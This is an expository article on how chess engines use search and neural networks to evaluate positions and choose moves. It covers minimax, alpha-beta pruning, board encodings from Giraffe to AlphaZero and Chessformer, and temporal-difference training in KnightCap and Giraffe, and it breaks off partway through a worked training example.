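# How neural networks learn to evaluate chess positions and predict moves, from Giraffe to AlphaZero and after

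## What a chess program computes, and which parts can be learned

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Almost every engine since the 1950s has chosen its move by looking ahead. It tries out moves and replies in memory, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. Programmers used to write the scoring rules by hand, as well as the rules of thumb for which moves to try first. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015) describes an engine of the same name that learned from data how to score positions and which moves to try first. Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to do both using the rules of chess and games against itself. Neural networks now do the scoring in the strongest engines.

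### The game tree and minimax

In principle, anyone who knows the rules could play chess perfectly by listing every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until each line ends in mate or a draw, then working backwards from the endings. Because chess has no chance or hidden information, every position must be a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) sets out this argument and explains why the method is impractical. With about 30 legal moves in a position and 40 moves in a game, there are some 10¹²⁰ lines to work through. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives a slightly higher average of about 35 legal moves per position.

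The possible moves and replies form the game tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and a single move by one player is a ply. No program can search to the end of the tree, so it stops after some number of plies and estimates which side stands better in the positions it has reached, called leaves. This estimate is the evaluation.

Minimax is the rule for carrying leaf scores back to the root. Suppose White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, with positive scores favouring White:

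| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +9 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +5 | −6 |

Black picks the lowest number in each row, so the moves are worth +1, −7 and −6 to White, the same values as in Shannon's example. White takes the highest and plays A. Move B offers the best possible outcome, +9, but only if Black blunders, and minimax assumes that Black won't. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White moves. The resulting line of best moves (here A and the reply worth +1) is called the principal variation. Most programs keep scores from the point of view of the side to move and flip the sign at every ply, which gives the same result.

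### Why captures come first

A search to a fixed depth can stop in the middle of an exchange and misjudge the position. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives an example in which the last ply of the search is queen takes knight. A program that counts pieces at that point finds White a knight ahead, but Black recaptures on the next ply, and White has lost a queen for a knight. Searching deeper only moves the problem to the new last ply.

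Shannon's remedy was to evaluate only quiet positions. When a modern program reaches its depth limit, it therefore searches only captures until the exchanges are over before evaluating the position, a technique called quiescence search. Lai notes that programmers agree on including captures that win material but disagree about checks, promotions and much else.

Even with quiescence search, a program can treat a delayed loss as if it had been prevented, an error called the horizon effect. In an example that Marsland discusses, a bishop attacks Black's doomed queen along a diagonal, and Black can block the attack with one pawn after another. An eight-ply search could wrongly show that four pawns had saved the queen, when they had only delayed its loss beyond the depth limit. Quiescence search also makes positions easier to evaluate, since the program rarely has to evaluate one halfway through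 an exchange. A program that plays without search doesn't have this advantage.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Minimax visits every leaf, but most of those visits are unnecessary. In the table, once the program has finished with move A, White is sure of +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so B can be worth at most −7 whatever the other two replies score, and the program drops it. If the first reply to C scores −6, the program drops C too. It then reaches the same answer after looking at five leaves instead of nine. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds it tracks, which are the scores White and Black can already guarantee.

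The saving depends on luck or good judgement about order. Had the program taken the moves in the order B, C, A, no reply would ever have fallen below the best score so far, and it would have looked at all nine leaves. For a tree with W moves at every position and a depth of D plies, Marsland quotes the minimum number of leaves that Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved:

W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round D/2 up and down. For W = 3 and D = 2, the formula gives the five leaves above. For 35 moves per position and a depth of four plies, it gives 2,449 leaves, compared with 1,500,625 for plain minimax. Perfect move ordering lets a program look about twice as far ahead in the same time.

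Engines get close to that ideal by using simple rules to choose which moves to try first: the move that came out best in an earlier, shallower search, captures of valuable pieces by less valuable ones, and moves that refuted similar lines. In *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994) measured three tournament programs, one each for chess, checkers and Othello, on 20 test positions. Where a cutoff occurred and the program had searched deeply below it, the first move tried caused the cutoff in more than 90 to 95% of cases. Near the leaves, where most of the tree lies, the chess program's figure fell to roughly 90%.

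Alpha-beta never changes the result of the search. Current engines also skip or shorten lines that merely look bad, which can change it. Stockfish's developers put the effective number of moves per ply in version 15.1 of their open-source engine at about 1.5 at depth 50. They accept that this selective search misses some short mates that plain minimax would find at a much lower depth.

### The hand-written evaluation

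Shannon offered the first formula for scoring a position. For each item below, the program subtracts Black's count from White's and multiplies the difference by a weight. It then adds the results to get the score.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move | 0.1 |

The king's weight is greater than that of everything else on the board combined, so checkmate counts for more than any gain of material. If White is a knight ahead and two pawns behind, and has one more doubled pawn and six more legal moves than Black, the score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = +1.1, an advantage of about one pawn. Shannon described the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1 as rough estimates and left the formula open-ended.

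By 2015 Stockfish, then the strongest engine, had a far longer version. Lai lists nine parts:

| Part | What it scored |
|---|---|
| Material | The worth of each piece, with adjustments for combinations (two bishops earn more than twice one bishop) |
| Piece-square tables | A bonus or penalty for the square a piece stands on, wherever the other pieces are |
| Pawn structure | Passed, isolated, backward and unsupported pawns, among others |
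| Piece-specific terms | For example, a rook on a file without pawns |
| Mobility | Available moves, ignoring squares that a cheaper enemy piece controls |
| King safety | The number and closeness of attackers, the pawn shelter, castling rights |
| Threats | Penalties for undefended pieces, bonuses for defended ones |
| Space | Safe empty squares on a player's own side |
| Drawishness | A scaling towards zero when the remaining material usually leads to a draw |

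Such a function relies on human knowledge for both its terms and their weights. The weights are easier for a machine to learn. Shannon had already imagined a second program that would vary the weights and keep the values that won the most games. Finding the terms is harder, and Lai wanted Giraffe to do it.

The units of the score are arbitrary. As Lai points out, a search works with any score that rises with the chance of winning. Scores were traditionally measured in pawns, but Stockfish now scales its output so that +1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent and 0.0 means an almost certain draw. Learned evaluations often predict the result directly, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

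Programmers can also replace the evaluation without changing the search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that when the project added a neural evaluation in 2020, either the neural or the hand-written version could supply scores to the same alpha-beta search. The project removed the hand-written version in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, so Lai's list describes a component that Stockfish no longer has. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, relies on a neural network for its scores.

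### Two functions to learn

The evaluation function gives the whole position one number, which indicates who stands better. The other function a program can learn is the policy, which gives each legal move a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. If there are three legal moves, a policy of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 favours the second.

The rules for ordering moves in alpha-beta are a crude policy. Shannon proposed something closer to a full policy, a function h(P, M) to decide whether move M in position P was worth exploring at all. It would give high values to checks, captures and attacks, and the program would demand higher values the deeper it searched. The argument for searching selectively came from how people play. Shannon cites an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, examined 16 lines and 44 positions before choosing a move. Lai makes the same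 point with the 1997 match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue. Kasparov could have considered perhaps three to five positions a second and Deep Blue about 200 million, yet they played at about the same strength. Selective search is risky because a strong move, such as a queen sacrifice, often looks terrible at first, and the program may never look at the second move of the combination.

The program can also use either function to choose a move without searching deeper. With an evaluation, it makes each legal move, scores the resulting position and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off, which takes about 35 evaluations. With a policy, it does one computation and plays the move with the highest probability. Evaluations always produce a ranking of moves, but a policy can identify the best move without indicating whether the position is winning or hopeless.

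A perfect evaluation function or a perfect move predictor would make search unnecessary. In practice both make mistakes, and search corrects some of them by following the moves until the consequences are easier to judge. This produces a better score and a better choice of move, which can then be used to train the two functions that guided the search.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. In Klein's first example, a neuron predicts whether a bad player will win. One input is 1 if the player is a queen up, the other is 1 if the opponent is weak, and each is otherwise 0. With a bias of −10 and two weights of 6, the sum is +2 when both conditions hold and negative otherwise. The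 activation function turns negative sums into 0 and all others into 1, so the neuron predicts a win only when both conditions hold.

A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given position are its activations, and one computation from the network's input to its output is a forward pass. Shannon's formula is a weighted sum of quantities that a person chose, so it is in effect one neuron without an activation function. Extra layers allow a network to build its own quantities from simpler inputs, but only if there are activation functions between the layers, often just max(0, x). Without these, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum.

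Training sets the weights using examples, each paired with a target. A number called the loss measures how far the output is from the target. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose Klein's neuron again starts with arbitrary values: a bias of 1, weights of 2 and 3, and a smooth activation function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that converts any sum to a number between 0 and 1. For a player who is a queen up against a strong opponent, the sum is 3 and the output is 0.95, but the target is 0. The squared error increases at a rate of about 0.086 with both the bias and the first weight. It does not depend on the second weight, because that weight's input is 0. With a learning rate (step size) of 10, the bias and the first weight each fall by 0.86, and the output drops to 0.78. Training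 a chess network means repeating this adjustment over millions of positions.

An evaluation network has a single output. A policy network typically has one output per possible move, and a final step converts these outputs into probabilities. The training targets may come from game results, another engine's scores or the program's own searches, and this choice determines whose knowledge the network learns. A network can memorise its training positions without learning anything general, so researchers test it on positions left out of its training.

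### Measuring strength

Chess players and engines both have Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half a point, so a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 75%. Frequent draws shrink the rating differences between top engines. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo points. Measuring differences reliably at this level takes tens of thousands of games.

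Rating differences are meaningful only within one pool of players. In February 2026, Stockfish 18 had a rating of 3612 on *CEGT*, a rating list for engines (Schüle, 2026), and 4103 on a list from CCRL (2026). The CCRL list covers Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and uses a different time limit and different opponents, so the gap of almost 500 points doesn't show whether the engine was stronger in one than in the other. The international federation requires a rating of 2500 for the grandmaster title, but placing Stockfish on that human scale would require a person to win or draw at least a handful of games against it.

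An Elo rating also measures the strength of the whole program. Klein recalls that the engine Fruit beat many rivals with a rather simple evaluation because it used the time saved to search deeper. A rise in rating may come from a more accurate network, a faster one, or a better search, so researchers have to test each part separately to find the cause.

Lai's stated aim was to investigate "how much chess knowledge can be learned entirely through self-discovery". The answer depends on what people had already supplied through the inputs, the targets and the search, and on what counts as knowledge. A network that scores rooks higher on open files may have learned something like the rule in a chess book, or it may have learned thousands of separate patterns that happen to agree with the rule. It would win the same games either way, so game results can't distinguish the two.

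## How a board position is turned into numbers

A neural network takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, so a programmer has to decide how to turn a chess position into such a list. Most encodings contain enough information to reconstruct the position, but they differ in how much the network has to learn. One encoding may give only the piece on each square, so the network has to learn from examples that bishops attack along diagonals. Another may also include which squares are attacked.

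### The bitmap and Lai's objection

The simplest encoding has one number for every combination of piece type and square. With 12 piece types (White's and Black's pieces count separately) and 64 squares, that makes 768 numbers. Each is 1 if that type of piece is on that square and 0 otherwise. Lai noted that many earlier chess networks had used this bitmap encoding, and predicted that it would work badly.

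The objection is that the distance between two bitmaps doesn't reflect how similar the positions are in chess terms. A network generalises most easily when similar inputs call for similar outputs. Suppose White has a king on g1 and a bishop on c4, and Black has a king on g8 and a pawn on f7, which the bishop attacks. Moving the bishop to b3 should hardly change the evaluation, because it would still attack the pawn, whereas on f1 it would attack nothing. Yet either move changes the bitmap by the same amount, turning one 1 into a 0 and one 0 into a 1. The first layer also has a separate weight for each square, so training on examples with a bishop on c4 doesn't change the weight for a bishop on b3, whose input is 0.

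Lai instead gave the network each piece's coordinates. A bishop on (3, 4) that moves one square diagonally might land on (2, 3), while one that moves three squares might land on (6, 1), so the longer move changes the input more.

### Giraffe's 363 features

The core of Giraffe's encoding is a list of pieces. Each side has 16 slots: one for the king, one for the queen, two each for rooks, bishops and knights, and eight for pawns. Each slot records the piece's coordinates, whether it is still on the board, and its least valuable attacker and defender. If a player promotes a pawn to a second queen, the new queen has no slot, so the encoding also counts the pieces of each type.

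The other features are the side to move, the castling rights, the distance each queen, rook and bishop can slide in each direction, and the least valuable attacker and defender of every square on the board. Giraffe uses 363 features in total. Many of them follow from the others, but Lai thought a network would struggle to work out who controls a square from a list organised by piece. Lai also tried adding the available moves of kings, knights and pawns, but this brought no improvement, apparently because the network could learn those movements by itself. The piece lists mattered most, and Giraffe played reasonably well with them alone.

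Lai chose among candidate encodings by testing how well networks could use them to imitate Stockfish. The test used 5 million positions from games between grandmasters or between computers, each labelled with Stockfish's evaluation. Lai hoped an encoding flexible enough to represent Stockfish's knowledge would also suit knowledge nobody had found yet.

This procedure qualifies Lai's claim that Giraffe uses self-play to discover "all its domain-specific knowledge". Lai used Stockfish's scores to help choose the inputs to the final evaluation network, though not to train it. Those inputs provide information that Stockfish's hand-written function uses to calculate its mobility and threat terms, so the network had less to learn than it would have had with a plain board.

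### AlphaZero's planes

Lai also co-wrote the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which encodes a chess position as 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one number per square. Fourteen planes describe a single position: six for the player's piece types, six for the opponent's, and two that record whether the position has occurred before. The input includes these planes for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. The other seven give the player's colour, the move number, the four castling rights and the number of moves without progress, since 50 such moves make a draw. The planes always show the board from the perspective of the player to move.

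These inputs use the rules of chess but no ideas about good play. There are no attack maps or piece values. The 12 piece planes for the current position contain the same 768 bits that Lai had rejected. The table compares them with Giraffe's features for the example position, with White to move. (Giraffe rescales the coordinates, which appear here as plain file and rank numbers.)

| | AlphaZero | Giraffe |
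|---|---|---|
| White bishop on c4 | 1 at c4 in the plane for the player's bishops | Present; file 3, rank 4; no attacker or defender; can slide 2, 2, 2 and 3 squares |
| White king on g1 | 1 at g1 in the plane for the player's king | Present; file 7, rank 1; no attacker or defender |
| Black pawn on f7 | 1 at f7 in the plane for the opponent's pawns | Present; file 6, rank 7; attacker: bishop; defender: king |
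| Black king on g8 | 1 at g8 in the plane for the opponent's king | Present; file 7, rank 8; no attacker or defender |
| Empty square d5 | 0 in all 12 piece planes | Attacker: bishop |
| Material | No entry | One white bishop, one black pawn |

AlphaZero makes up for the bare input with convolutional layers. Such a layer uses a small filter to calculate a new number for each square from that square and its neighbours, typically the eight around it. The filter's weights are the same everywhere on the board, so if it learns to detect a pawn on c3 defending a bishop on d4, it also detects a pawn on d4 defending a bishop on e5. The network can therefore apply what it learns on one square to others, which is much of what Lai thought the bitmap lacked.

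Convolutions suit chess less well than Go, for which DeepMind first developed the method. Silver and colleagues point out that the rules of Go are the same across the board and depend on adjacent points, whereas in chess a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the board in one move. A 3×3 filter reaches one square further with each layer, so information takes seven layers to get from a1 to h8, a distance a bishop can cover in one move.

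### Testing the bitmap

Sabatelli, Bidoia and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Chess Positions with Deep Neural Networks and Limited Lookahead*, tested the bitmap on a task much like the one Lai had used to select features. They scored about 3 million positions with Stockfish, then trained networks to sort the positions into classes based on those scores. The bitmap worked well, even in a plain network without convolutions. This network classified 96.1% of unseen positions correctly with three classes (winning, losing and drawn, divided at an advantage of 1.5 pawns) and 93.4% with 15 classes. A small convolutional network classified 95.2% correctly with three classes and 87.1% with 15.

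Sabatelli and colleagues also replaced the 1 for each piece with its traditional value, such as 9 for a queen. This lowered the plain network's accuracy to 93.6% with three classes and 87.3% with 15. The values add no information, because the bitmap already has separate inputs for each piece type. The first layer could also cancel them by shrinking its weights, so the drop must come from how the network trained. The experiment shows that a bitmap can work, but it did not compare bitmaps with Giraffe's coordinates.

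*DeepChess* (2017) reports grandmaster-level play with an evaluation network that also used no hand-made features. Stockfish's small evaluation networks, known as NNUE, take lists of yes-or-no features such as piece locations as input (Lombardo, 2024, *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks*).

Some evidence does favour hand-made inputs. In *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* (2023), Czech, Blüml and colleagues started from planes similar to AlphaZero's and added facts that a network could in principle compute: the squares each side occupies, the material count and difference, which pieces are giving check, whether the players have bishops on opposite colours, and a chessboard pattern. They also removed the player's colour and the move number. The revised inputs raised playing strength by 96.7 ± 30.4 Elo points. Predictions of the game result improved, while accuracy in predicting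 moves stayed about the same.

That is a large gain, given that the network already had the information in another form. But Czech and colleagues trained on just over a million human games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million games of self-play, and a network with fewer examples has more to gain from being given facts it would otherwise have to learn to work out. They also changed all the inputs at once, so the result doesn't show which changes helped.

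### Positions as text

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) encoded the position as a line of text. They began with FEN, a standard notation that lists the pieces rank by rank, followed by the side to move, castling rights, any possible en passant capture and two move counters. FEN abbreviates runs of empty squares, but they wrote each empty square as a dot, so the fourth rank of the example position becomes "..B.....". After padding, every position has 77 symbols, or tokens.

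FEN leaves out the earlier moves, so the network can't detect a draw by threefold repetition. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate check for moves that would complete the repetition. AlphaZero's repetition planes and eight-position history give its network this information.

The tokens go into a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The network converts each token to a list of numbers, a vector, and updates all the vectors layer by layer through a process called attention. Each token i produces a query vector qᵢ and each token j a key vector kⱼ, both of length d, and the network calculates a score for every pair:

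score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Attention converts the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1, then uses them to take a weighted average of information from all the tokens. Each layer has several units, called heads, that do this in parallel with different learned parameters. Any square can use information from any other in a single layer, even if they are as far apart as a1 and h8.

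Attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens, so a network that received only the symbols couldn't tell a piece on c4 from the same piece on f1. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added a learned vector for each place in the sequence. These vectors initially contain no information about the board's geometry, so the network must learn from its training data that the 1st and 64th squares are at opposite ends of a diagonal.

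In a side experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, their transformer solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, while a convolutional network solved 17.3%. This is weak evidence against convolutions, because they gave the convolutional network the board as a single plane, with one number per square to identify the piece, and did not tune it extensively. They expected a design closer to AlphaZero's to do much better.

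### Chessformer and the geometry of the board

Many transformers for language and images use position encodings that weaken attention between distant tokens. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) argue that these encodings suit chess poorly, because the far end of a bishop's diagonal may matter more to it than the square beside it. They developed a transformer for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a later version in *Chessformer*.

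Chessformer represents a position as 64 tokens, one per square. Each token contains 12 numbers that identify the piece on its square, all zeros if the square is empty, and 12 more for each of the seven previous positions. The version trained for Leela adds castling rights, repetitions and a few other facts to every token, although early experiments showed no benefit from adding them.

The new part is Geometric Attention Bias, or GAB, which adds a number bᵢⱼ to the attention score for each pair of squares:

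score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + bᵢⱼ

The network calculates these numbers afresh for each position. In the small model that Monroe and colleagues used to test the method, the steps are as follows:

1. Reduce each of the 64 square vectors to 8 numbers and join them into a list of 512.
2. Compress the list to 32 numbers that summarise the whole board.
3. From this summary, calculate 32 coefficients for each attention head.
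4. Multiply each coefficient by one of 32 learned templates, which are 64×64 tables with an entry for every pair of squares, and add up the results.

The sum is the head's table of biases. All layers share the same templates but mix them differently. The templates can represent any relationship between squares, including one that holds only in certain positions, and nobody programs piece movements into them. In one head, the biases cover a wide range of piece movements early in the game and mostly king moves near the end.

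Monroe and colleagues give an example with a white rook on c1. The biases favour squares a rook's move away, while the ordinary attention scores favour important pieces anywhere on the board. Their sum directs the rook's square to a pinned black knight on c5. Measurements on Maia-3, a Chessformer trained to predict human moves, suggest that this pattern is typical, with the biases mostly reflecting the fixed geometry of the board and the ordinary scores depending much more on the position. For a given square, the biases in two different positions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary scores.

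The 2024 version used a simpler scheme, in which the learned vectors for each pair of squares were the same in every position. Monroe and Chalmers found that most heads in this version, too, had learned to focus on squares a bishop's, knight's, rook's or king's move away, even when that piece was no longer on the board. Proximity by itself had little effect. The network had learned from games the lines along which pieces slide, which Lai had given to Giraffe directly.

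To measure what GAB contributes, Monroe and colleagues trained small models that differed in their position encoding. The "absolute" encoding adds a learned vector for each square, much as Ruoss and colleagues did. The "relative" encoding adds a bias that depends only on how many files and ranks separate two squares. The models played without search, and their Elo ratings are relative to the absolute encoding, which is set at zero.

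| Encoding | Parameters (millions) | Operations per position (millions) | Puzzles solved | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 3.67 | 210 | 61.0% | 0 ± 18 |
| Relative | 3.67 | 210 | 63.2% | 40 ± 18 |
| GAB | 4.01 | 228 | 64.2% | 83 ± 18 |
| GAB, smaller model | 2.51 | 131 | 61.5% | −4 ± 18 |

GAB scored 83 Elo points higher than the absolute encoding and 3.2 percentage points higher on puzzles. The full GAB model is about 9% larger, but size is unlikely to explain the gain, because the smaller GAB model roughly matched the absolute encoding with 68% of the parameters and 62% of the computation. All these models are far smaller than Leela's full Chessformer, which has 191 million parameters, and GAB's advantage may differ at that scale.

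### Encoding the move

A policy network also needs an encoding for its output. AlphaZero represents each move as a square on one of 73 planes, where the square is the one the piece leaves and the plane gives the type of move. Fifty-six planes stand for moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, eight for knight moves, and nine for promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. Moving a bishop from c4 to b3, for example, is the entry at c4 on the plane for "one square south-west". There are 4,672 combinations of square and plane. Many are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probabilities to zero.

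Chessformer uses a form of attention to score moves. It calculates a query for each starting square and a key for each destination, then multiplies them to fill a 64×64 table of scores. The score for a bishop move from c4 to b3 is in row c4, column b3. Chessformer treats castling as a king move of two squares and adjusts promotion scores for the new piece.

The choice of encoding seems to matter less for the output than for the input. Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves, which trained slightly more slowly but reached almost the same final strength. Monroe and colleagues value the table mainly because it makes the network easier to interpret, and report that it does not reduce performance.

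### How Lai's argument held up

Lai's prediction about bitmaps was wrong. AlphaZero and Chessformer both take as input the bits Lai rejected, arranged by square, and both became far stronger than Giraffe. Silver and colleagues found that training worked with many reasonable encodings.

Lai's argument that a network learns faster when it doesn't have to treat every square as unrelated to the others is better supported. Convolutions and GAB both address this problem inside the network instead of in the input, and the Chessformer experiment shows a clear benefit from doing it well. Coordinates solve it only partly. They place c5 closer to c4 than b3 is, yet a bishop on c5 stands on a dark square and can never attack the pawn on f7. Giraffe needed its mobility and attack features partly because coordinates don't capture how the pieces move.

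Lai's choice of features may still have been right for Giraffe, which trained for three days on a single 20-core computer. Czech and colleagues' gain from redundant features suggests that ready-made knowledge can still help when training data is limited. None of these experiments compared Giraffe's features with a bitmap in the same network on the same data.

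## Learning to score positions: KnightCap, Giraffe and DeepChess

Once a program can turn a position into numbers, it needs a target score to train on. The networks that Sabatelli and colleagues tested were trained to match Stockfish's scores, so at best they would have learned to judge positions as Stockfish does. Without a stronger engine to copy, a program can train on the results of games, or on its own evaluations from later in the same game. KnightCap in the late 1990s and Giraffe in 2015 relied mainly on their own later evaluations, while DeepChess in 2016 relied on results.

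### Temporal-difference learning

A game's result is weak evidence about any one position in it. A player may make 39 good moves, blunder on the 40th and lose, and a program that trains on the result will then lower its scores for all 40 positions. Temporal-difference learning instead compares each evaluation with the ones that follow it. Suppose a program scores its position at +0.3, and on its next turn at −0.5. At least one of these scores is wrong, probably the earlier one, because the later position is closer to the end of the game. Training therefore moves the earlier score towards the later one. Lai points out that this applies most of the correction to the blunder and little to the good moves before it.

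A function that scores every position as 0 is perfectly consistent but useless, so some positions need a score that training can't change. These are usually the final positions of games, which the program scores by the actual result instead of its own evaluation. The result corrects the evaluation just before the end, and in later games that corrected evaluation corrects the ones before it.

To write this as a formula, let x₁, x₂, … be the positions a program faces on its turns in one game, and J(x, w) its evaluation of position x with weights w. The temporal difference is the change from one turn to the next:

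dₜ = J(xₜ₊₁, w) − J(xₜ, w)

After the game, the program updates its weights:

w ← w + α Σₜ ∇J(xₜ, w) · [dₜ + λdₜ₊₁ + λ²dₜ₊₂ + …]

The gradient ∇J lists how fast the evaluation rises as each weight increases, and α is the learning rate. If the bracket is positive, the game went better than the program expected at xₜ, so the update raises the evaluation of xₜ. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later changes count. With λ = 0, the program trains only on its next evaluation. With λ = 1, the differences add up to the final result minus the current evaluation, so it trains on the result alone. The method's full name is TD(λ). (Lai's thesis and the KnightCap papers print dₜ in every term of the bracket, which must be a misprint, because the terms would then not add up to the result when λ = 1.)

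The best-known early success was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program. According to Lai, it started from random weights, reached master level after 1.5 million games against itself, and chose its moves by evaluating the positions one move ahead. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver give several reasons in *KnightCap* why backgammon suited the method. The program could play games quickly, similar positions tended to have similar values, the dice forced it to explore, and looking one move ahead was good enough against people. In chess, moving one piece by one square can turn a win into a loss, and a program usually has to search ahead to detect this.

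Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess, from 1995, combined a learned neural evaluation with the search of an existing program, GNU Chess. NeuroChess won about 13% of its games against GNU Chess, which Thrun blamed on the network's slowness. The network took about 100 times as long to evaluate a position as GNU Chess's weighted sum did, so NeuroChess could not search as deeply in the same time.

### KnightCap learns at the leaves

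KnightCap, by Jonathan Baxter, Andrew Tridgell and Lex Weaver, avoided slow networks by evaluating positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features, like Shannon's formula but far longer. It learned only the weights, using a new way of combining temporal differences with a deep search.

A program that searches chooses its move using its evaluation of the leaf at the end of the principal variation, not of the position on the board. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture. White is a queen behind on the current board, but the material is level again at the leaf. Training on the current board would push the weights towards predicting recaptures, which the search already finds.

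The algorithm, TDLeaf(λ), therefore does the following:

1. Search from each position xₜ in the game and store the leaf of the principal variation.
2. Calculate the differences between the evaluations of successive leaves, with the game result as the last value.
3. Apply the TD(λ) update, with each leaf in place of xₜ.

The gradient is easy to calculate because the search score is the leaf's evaluation, passed up the tree unchanged. A tiny change to a weight alters that evaluation but not which leaf the search selects, unless two lines are tied. Baxter and colleagues expected ties to be very rare and broke them arbitrarily.

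They made two adjustments for chess. First, they used the function tanh to convert scores to the range from −1 to 1, scaled so that an extra pawn in a level position was worth 0.25. For a side a queen ahead, another pawn changed the score by less than 0.002, so KnightCap learned little from fluctuations in games it was already winning. Second, they ignored any rise in the score after an opponent's move that KnightCap had not predicted. The rise might only mean the opponent had blundered, and they did not want the program to learn to expect blunders.

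At the start of the main experiment, KnightCap's only nonzero weights were the piece values (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen). It played people and programs on the Free Internet Chess Server, where its rating settled at about 1650 before the learning began. After 308 games and three days of learning with λ = 0.7, Baxter and colleagues put the rating at 2150. *TDLeaf(λ)*, a companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver on the same run, gives 2110. The margin of error was about 50 points, and either figure is around the level of a human master.

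Three other runs help to explain the improvement:

| Starting weights | How it learned | Games | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece values only | Leaves, online opponents | 308 | 1650 to 2110–2150 |
| Piece values only | Positions on the board, online opponents | 300 | Gained about 200 points |
| Every weight equal to a pawn | Leaves, online opponents | Over 1,000 | About 1250 to 1550 |
| Piece values only | Leaves, self-play | 600 | Scored 11% against the version that had learned online |

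Training at the leaves gained more than twice as many rating points as training on the board positions, in about the same number of games. Starting with sensible piece values mattered even more, probably because it put the other weights close to good values. Self-play failed because neither chess nor KnightCap's search involves randomness, so the program kept playing nearly the same game. Online opponents also exposed weaknesses it would not have found by itself. As KnightCap improved, it faced stronger opponents, because most players on the server preferred opponents of their own strength.

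The learned weights outperformed Baxter and colleagues' hand-chosen weights by perhaps 50 to 100 rating points. This is fairly direct evidence for learning, because the features and the search were the same. But people had supplied all the features, which by then numbered 5,872. Many of these were one idea repeated for all 64 squares and for four stages of the game. The features also made KnightCap about ten times slower than Crafty, the best program with public source code at the time. KnightCap easily beat versions of Crafty that could search no deeper than it did, but routinely lost to faster programs that searched deeper. Baxter and colleagues doubted that a better evaluation could make up the difference, because it would have to predict tactics without looking ahead.

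### How Lai trained Giraffe

Lai kept TDLeaf(λ) but replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, so that the program could build its own features from the 363 inputs. The network has two hidden layers and outputs a value between −1 and 1. It first processes facts about pieces, squares and the whole position separately, then combines them. Lai expected that connecting such different kinds of input earlier would help little and would risk memorising the training data.

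Giraffe also learned through self-play, so Lai had to solve the problem that had made self-play fail for KnightCap. He took 5 million positions from a database of computer games and played one random legal move in each before using it as a starting point. With about 35 legal moves per position, this gave some 175 million possible starting points. The random moves also created lopsided positions, such as ones where a player has just left a queen open to capture. These seldom arise in games between strong engines, but a search encounters them constantly, so the evaluation has to handle them.

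Lai first trained the network for a few seconds to copy a simple function that counted material. In principle TDLeaf(λ) can start from random weights, but Lai expected this to take extremely long. On the TalkChess forum, writing as matthewlai, in *Giraffe dissertation, and now open source*, Lai later said that starting from a richer function, which included mobility and some king safety, had made little difference. The main training then repeated these steps:

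1. Pick 256 positions and apply a random move to each.
2. From each one, have Giraffe play 12 moves against itself, recording the score from every search.
3. Add up the changes in the score, multiplying a change m moves from the start by 0.7ᵐ. The total is the error for the starting position.
4. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the error.

The discount reflects uncertainty about which evaluations were wrong. When the score jumps, the error is most likely in the evaluation just before the jump, but an earlier one may also have been wrong.

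Lai gives an example in which the score starts at 10 and changes three times in 12 moves:

| Moves from the start | New score | Change | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | +10 | 0.7 | +7.00 |
| 4 | −10 | −30 | 0.7⁴ = 0.240 | −7.20 |
| 7 | 40 | +50 | 0.7⁷ = 0.082 | +4.12 |

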